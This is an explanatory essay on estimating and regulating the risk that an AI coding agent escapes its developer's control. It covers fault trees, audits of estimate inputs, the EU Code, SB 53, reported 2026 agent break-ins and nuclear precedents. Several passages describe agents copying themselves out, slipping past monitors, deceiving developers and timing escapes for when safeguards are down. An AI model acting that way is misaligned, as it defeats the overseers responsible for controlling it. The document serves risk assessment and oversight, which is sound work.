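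In an inability argument, a capability score can be enough on its own. Suppose tests put the probability that the model has a necessary ability between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. The risk is then at most about 1 in 1,000, so a company with that limit would not need a propensity estimate. This would not be clear from variance shares, because propensity would still account for 57% of the uncertainty, even though all of that uncertainty is below the limit and doesn't affect the decision.

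Evidence that a model lacks an ability rules out an outcome only if every route to that outcome requires the ability. In the fault tree, a copy of the model could leave through a gap in the network filter or by using a stolen password. Evidence that the model can't steal passwords would rule out only the second route.

Capability evidence also matters greatly when a new ability opens a previously closed route. SaferAI's researchers found that their simulated experts often described such narrow bottlenecks. For a sabotage attack on large infrastructure, the experts thought late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits. They expected a model that solved every benchmark task to manage real tasks too, which would raise the attack's chance of success.

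In the Shapley example, raising capability from 0.02 to 0.67 multiplied the risk by about 33, and raising it from there to 1 could multiply the risk by only another 1.5. A capability test is therefore most useful when a model is close to acquiring a missing ability. After that, further gains affect the risk mainly through the other links, such as by making the model better at getting past a monitor.

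### Are propensity and safeguards becoming measurable?

Someone could object that the 83% reflects the width of the range the assessor chose for propensity, and that this range is getting narrower. Testers now count misbehaviour over hundreds of staged runs and plant attacks to see how many a monitor catches. If such evidence narrowed propensity to between 0.001 and 0.01, its share of the variance would fall from 83% to 24%, and recovery would become the largest source of uncertainty at 51%. The top of the result's range would be about 115 times the bottom, instead of 24,000 times.

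These shares can indeed change, as the objection holds. Whether the range has already narrowed that much depends on how well test results carry over to real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, reward hacking and autonomous replication. The ratings cover whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last criterion.

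The reviewers judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a rating of the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the most evidence, but the prompts were artificial, so it was unclear whether the models were deceiving on purpose. For autonomous replication, the two available studies had opposite results. The review covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out newer tests such as AM-Bench.

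The reviewers also suggest that there may be a limit to how good the evidence can get. A fully realistic test of whether a dangerous system would escape must give it a real chance to do so, which responsible researchers won't allow.

Suppose staged tests measure a model's rate of attempts to within a factor of two either way, but the rate in real use could be ten times higher or lower than in the tests. Combining the two errors gives a range for the real-use rate whose top is about 120 times its bottom. Running four times as many tests would halve the sampling error on the log scale, but the top would still be about 105 times the bottom. To narrow the range much more, testers would have to make the tests more like real use.

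Safeguards are easier to measure because a company can test the same monitor that it uses in practice. If 16 of 100 planted attempts get past the monitor, the 90% range for that rate is about 10% to 22%, compared with 5% to 50% in the example. This would cut the spread of the final estimate only from about 24,000-fold to 19,000-fold, because most of the spread comes from uncertainty about propensity. For the assessor who assumes that the system will try, the same test would cut the spread from 63-fold to 35-fold. The measurement is therefore most useful to a company that no longer relies on propensity being low.

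The evidence also doesn't yet show which capabilities and propensities raise the risk most, or which combinations raise it by more than the sum of their individual effects. Stix and colleagues list both as open questions.

### Auditing someone else's estimate

An outside reader can check an estimate without repeating the work by labelling each input according to how it was obtained.

| Label | What it means | Example |
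|---|---|---|
| Measured | Somebody counted or timed the thing itself, under the conditions that the estimate covers | The number of agent runs in the company's logs |
| Extrapolated | Somebody measured something similar and stretched the result | Success on a 160-hour job, inferred from shorter tasks |
| Judged | People gave a value after considering the evidence | A panel's chance that a copy survives thirty days |
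| Assumed | The author chose a value without evidence for it | A zero chance of escape by any unlisted route |

In the bowtie study, the 60% failure rate for isolating an AI is an extrapolation, the 18% figure for a power-seeking AI is a judgment, and the barrier figures without a source are assumptions. In the worked example, the estimates for capability and safeguards are extrapolations, while those for propensity and recovery are judgments.

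Saltelli and colleagues describe a more detailed scoring system called *pedigree*. It grades a number on how closely the measured quantity stands in for the one that matters, how much data there is, how rigorous the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. The grades for data run from direct measurement of a large sample down to crude speculation. Four labels are enough for a first audit, which could go as follows:

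1. **Write down what the number refers to.** Note the event, the period and the deployments. If any of these is missing, the other checks can't settle whether the number is right.
2. **List every input, including the unwritten ones.** Carlucci and colleagues mark each element of a developer's safety arrangements as stated explicitly, stated implicitly or absent from the sources. Independence between links and a zero chance of unlisted routes are often implicit.
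3. **Label each input.** If an input combines several kinds of evidence, use the weakest label. A rate measured in staged tests and applied to real use is extrapolated, however many tests there were.
4. **Look for the evidence behind each label.** Carlucci and colleagues give each requirement one of three verdicts: evidenced, violated or unknown. They leave their model unchanged during this step, so that they don't quietly repair a gap that the audit should report.
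5. **Calculate the shares.** Work out how much of the uncertainty, and how much of the smallness, comes from each input. An input with a large share of the smallness and no share of the uncertainty is a fixed assumption that is holding the estimate down.
6. **Swap the judged and assumed inputs.** Replace each one with a value that a reasonable critic would defend, and set propensity to 1 at least once. Change several inputs together as well, because moving one at a time misses their combined effect. Note which swaps would change the decision.
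7. **Examine the weak and influential inputs first.** Saltelli and colleagues recommend giving the most scrutiny to assumptions that have poor support and a strong effect on the result.
8. **Ask what would make each input out of date.** Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumption, evidence and confidence behind every parameter, and updating the model when the evidence changes. A propensity value based on last year's model needs a new label as soon as the company deploys a much more capable one.

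## Reporting the estimate and deciding by it

After auditing the inputs to its estimate, a company has to report the result in a form that suits the decision. The table shows five forms, using the worked example of the coding agent that copies itself out of the company. The middle estimate in that example was 6 in a million a year.

| Form | In the example | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | About 3 in 10,000 (the average) | Adding up risks, or weighing a safeguard's cost against the loss it prevents |
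| Interval | 4 in 100 million to 9 in 10,000, with 90% confidence | Checking the risk against a limit, or choosing what to measure next |
| Order-of-magnitude band | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Sorting many risks by priority |
| Conditional statement | 0.6% if the agent is certain to try | Designing safeguards, or deciding when an estimate is out of date |
| Verbal rating | "Very low" | Informing the public, if there is a published scale |

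A verbal rating needs a published scale, and Anthropic's ratings don't have one. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, "very unlikely" covers any probability up to 10%, so a risk with that rating could be a hundred times a limit of 0.1%.

### Limits and rankings

Suppose the company's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The middle estimate is about one-seventeenth of the limit, the average is three times the limit, and the top of the interval is nine times the limit. The company should compare an upper bound with the limit, because it needs to know that the risk is acceptable even if its middle estimate is too low.

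The upper bound of a 90% interval can miss a rare disaster. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model is far more able and deceptive than it looks, in which case the company has a 66% chance of losing control of it, and that the risk is otherwise negligible. The bad case lies above the interval, so the upper bound is close to zero, but the average risk is 2.6%. It is safer to compare the higher of these two figures with the limit.

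Choosing between safeguards requires only ranking them by how much they reduce the risk. In the example, safeguards fail 16% of the time and recovery fails 5.5% of the time. A better monitor might cut the safeguard failure rate to 8%, and an agreement with hosting firms might cut the recovery failure rate to 1.1%. The agreement would reduce the risk fivefold and the monitor would halve it, whether the agent attempts an escape in one run in a million or in every run. Propensity, the least certain input, cancels out of the comparison unless one of the measures also changes it.

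Whether a safeguard is worth buying at all does depend on the level of risk. If a loss of control would cost $1.4 billion, the expected loss is about $8,000 a year at the middle estimate and about $8 million a year if the agent is certain to try. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year is worth buying only in the second case.

### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society widely. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets out one way to comply. Signatories commit to modelling each systemic risk and estimating its probability and severity, but the estimate can be in words. The Code's examples include "moderate" and "critical", as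 well as a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

Signatories also have to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and may proceed with a model only if it is. For loss of control, they use measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. Including propensities and risk estimates is optional. A company could therefore base its loss-of-control tiers entirely on autonomy scores, although capability accounted for less than 1% of the uncertainty in the worked example. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and such a tier is hard to set once a model passes nearly every task in the available tests.

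The Code does require a safety margin that allows for weak testing, later gains in capability, and safeguards that a model or user gets around. Signatories also explain, in a report to the EU's AI Office, why they consider the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that judgment. Such a conditional statement may be more useful to a regulator than a single percentage.

California's SB 53 (2025) sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

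SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material." It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they set and assess their own capability thresholds, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a numerical probability of loss of control.

### What regulators had enforced by late 2026

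The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

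The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their agents' break-ins after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to those incidents. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman says the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. As of early December, the only publicly known enforcement was requests for information.

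Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says it was a mistake to pass a narrower law than his earlier bill. Under SB 53, developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. An escaped copy that the company removed within thirty days might therefore go unreported, although such near misses are the best data for improving an estimate.

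The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued it (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026) over the incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. It also accuses the company of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

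### Where numerical limits come from

Aviation regulators derived their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each. A regulator setting a limit for loss of control would have no accident record to use and would have to decide how much risk society should accept.

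The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. If all roughly 95 American reactors were at that level, the country would expect about one such event a century. Core damage means the fuel overheats badly, which can happen without any radiation reaching the public. An equivalent limit for AI could apply to copies of a model running outside the company, whether or not they do any harm. Companies would see such events more often than disasters, so they could check their estimates sooner.

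Neither industry relies on probabilities alone. Aviation rules also forbid designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including finance and submarine operations, combine fixed requirements with probabilities. They doubt that AI developers can yet give firm guarantees, because nobody designs a model's internal workings part by part. Developers could still require that no single safeguard failure let an agent escape, since that rule applies to the safeguards and not the model.

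### The 1975 reactor study

American regulators once argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. By 1966, experts had recognised that a molten core in a large reactor could break through them. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was improbable, so they needed to estimate how likely one was. The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the NRC in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

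Critics attacked the study, especially its summary, which compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

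Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and about half of the reactor's core melted. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, so the study's estimate implied about a 2% chance of a melt by then. One accident can't settle whether the estimate was wrong. But even with the overall estimate in doubt, the study's ranking of causes was useful. It had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had focused on, and the accident fitted that finding.

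After the accident, regulators asked for similar studies of individual plants, and the NRC later adopted its benchmark for core damage. This sequence supports making loss-of-control estimates before anyone trusts the totals, provided that people use the first ones to find weaknesses and not to certify safety.

### Systems that choose when to fail

Unlike a faulty valve, an AI agent may be able to time its actions to when safeguards are down. Suppose two safeguards are each down 1% of the time, independently, so that both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. An agent that tries to escape at a random moment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding both down. But an agent that can tell when they are down, and needs ten minutes to copy itself out, can wait for a long enough gap. The relevant probability is then the chance that such a gap occurs during the year, which could be close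 to 100%. Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, so the record of past failures may also be incomplete.

Nuclear regulators also face strategic opponents, but they don't put them into the same calculation as accidents. The *Reactor Safety Study* left out sabotage. The NRC instead describes a hypothetical attacking force and has plants show in mock raids that their guards can defeat it. American insurers must similarly estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost, which they can do without knowing how likely the attacks are. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

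The nuclear precedent therefore supports two separate limits. One would cover agents that break rules to finish a task. A company can count these violations in its logs. The other would limit the chance that an agent succeeds if it tries to escape. In the worked example that chance is 0.16 × 0.055, or about 0.9%. Control evaluations, the AI equivalent of mock raids, could test part of it.

### The case against a single probability

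Lohn argues that probability suits randomness, while uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. His example is a six-sided die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six faces, so the *Belief* in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. The evidence rules out a star on two faces, so the *Plausibility* of a star, meaning whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between them is ignorance about the three unseen faces. Someone asked for the probability of a star might instead say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

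Lohn writes each judgement as a triplet: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert whose triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0] and another whose triplet is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] could both report a probability of 25%. The first has strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the second knows almost nothing and considers a catastrophe 99.7% plausible. A policymaker who hears only "25%" from both can't tell that the second case mainly calls for more research.

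The difference also affects how experts' answers combine. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and we combine their answers with Dempster's rule, a standard method. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If each expert instead assigns the rest to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 4%.

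Lohn's method can be applied to the question of whether a capable coding agent will attempt an escape this year. Suppose one expert has studied staged tests and gives [0.05, 0.60, 0.35], and another has studied the model's internal workings and gives [0.10, 0.10, 0.80]. To combine them, we multiply each entry in the first triplet by each entry in the second. A product supports an attempt if one expert's evidence points that way and the other's either agrees or is ignorance:

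for = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.08

against = 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.575

conflict = 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.065

ignorance = 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28

Yager's rule adds the conflict to the ignorance, which gives [0.08, 0.575, 0.345], so the Belief in an attempt is 8% and the Plausibility is 42.5%. (Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 8.6% and 38.5%.) With the other three links at their midpoints, the Belief in a loss of control is about 0.05% and the Plausibility is about 0.25%. If a company's limit is 0.1%, the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is above or below the limit.

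That accurately reports what the company knows, which a single probability would hide. The triplet also avoids a problem in the worked example, where about three quarters of the average came from the tail of a bell curve that nobody had evidence for.

The method has serious weaknesses, several of which Lohn acknowledges. Different rules for combining experts' judgments can give different results, some of them paradoxical. In an example from Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a tumour. Combining their judgments with Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both consider possible. Experts have also had less practice at judging Belief than probability, and their numbers would still be guesses about something nobody has observed.

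A company deciding on a release must also choose which end of the gap to compare with its limit. If it chooses Plausibility, a link with no evidence against it counts as 100%, which for propensity is the same as assuming that the system will try. The method is therefore better for reporting than for deciding. Lohn himself recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Asking this would take almost no effort, and the answers would show whether a low estimate rests on evidence of safety or on a lack of evidence of danger.

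### How estimates are misused

False precision is the easiest misuse to spot. Reporting a risk of 12.8% implies that someone could distinguish it from 12.7%. A company can avoid this by rounding to one digit, publishing the range, and labelling each input as measured, extrapolated, judged or assumed.

A company can also adjust its assumptions until the result falls within the limit. In the worked example, the average of 3 in 10,000 exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor lowers the top of the range for propensity from 10% to 1%, the average falls to less than 4 in 100,000 and the company passes. Nothing about the model or its safeguards has changed, and either range could look reasonable to a reader who sees only one.

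Publishing the assumptions before the test results come in and showing the result with propensity set to 100% both make this harder. Existing rules help only a little. Signatories of the EU Code keep a log of changes to their safety frameworks, and large developers in California must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Both rules cover the framework, so a company could change one input in one estimate without triggering either.

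The hardest problem is that developers set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether the result is acceptable. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends this arrangement, as long as government can check the companies' claims, because companies hold much of the expertise. Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter division of labour, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

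Whichever arrangement a government chooses, outsiders need to know what the reviewers could see, who paid them and whether the company could block publication. The Code gives evaluators of released models some protection, since a company that follows it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Its signatories also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely on examples the company chose. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A number is easier to prove false than the word "low", so the ban may encourage companies to avoid numbers.

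According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted assessments of internal use from public disclosure. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. The coding agent in the worked example runs inside the company, so the public would have no right to see the estimate of its risk.
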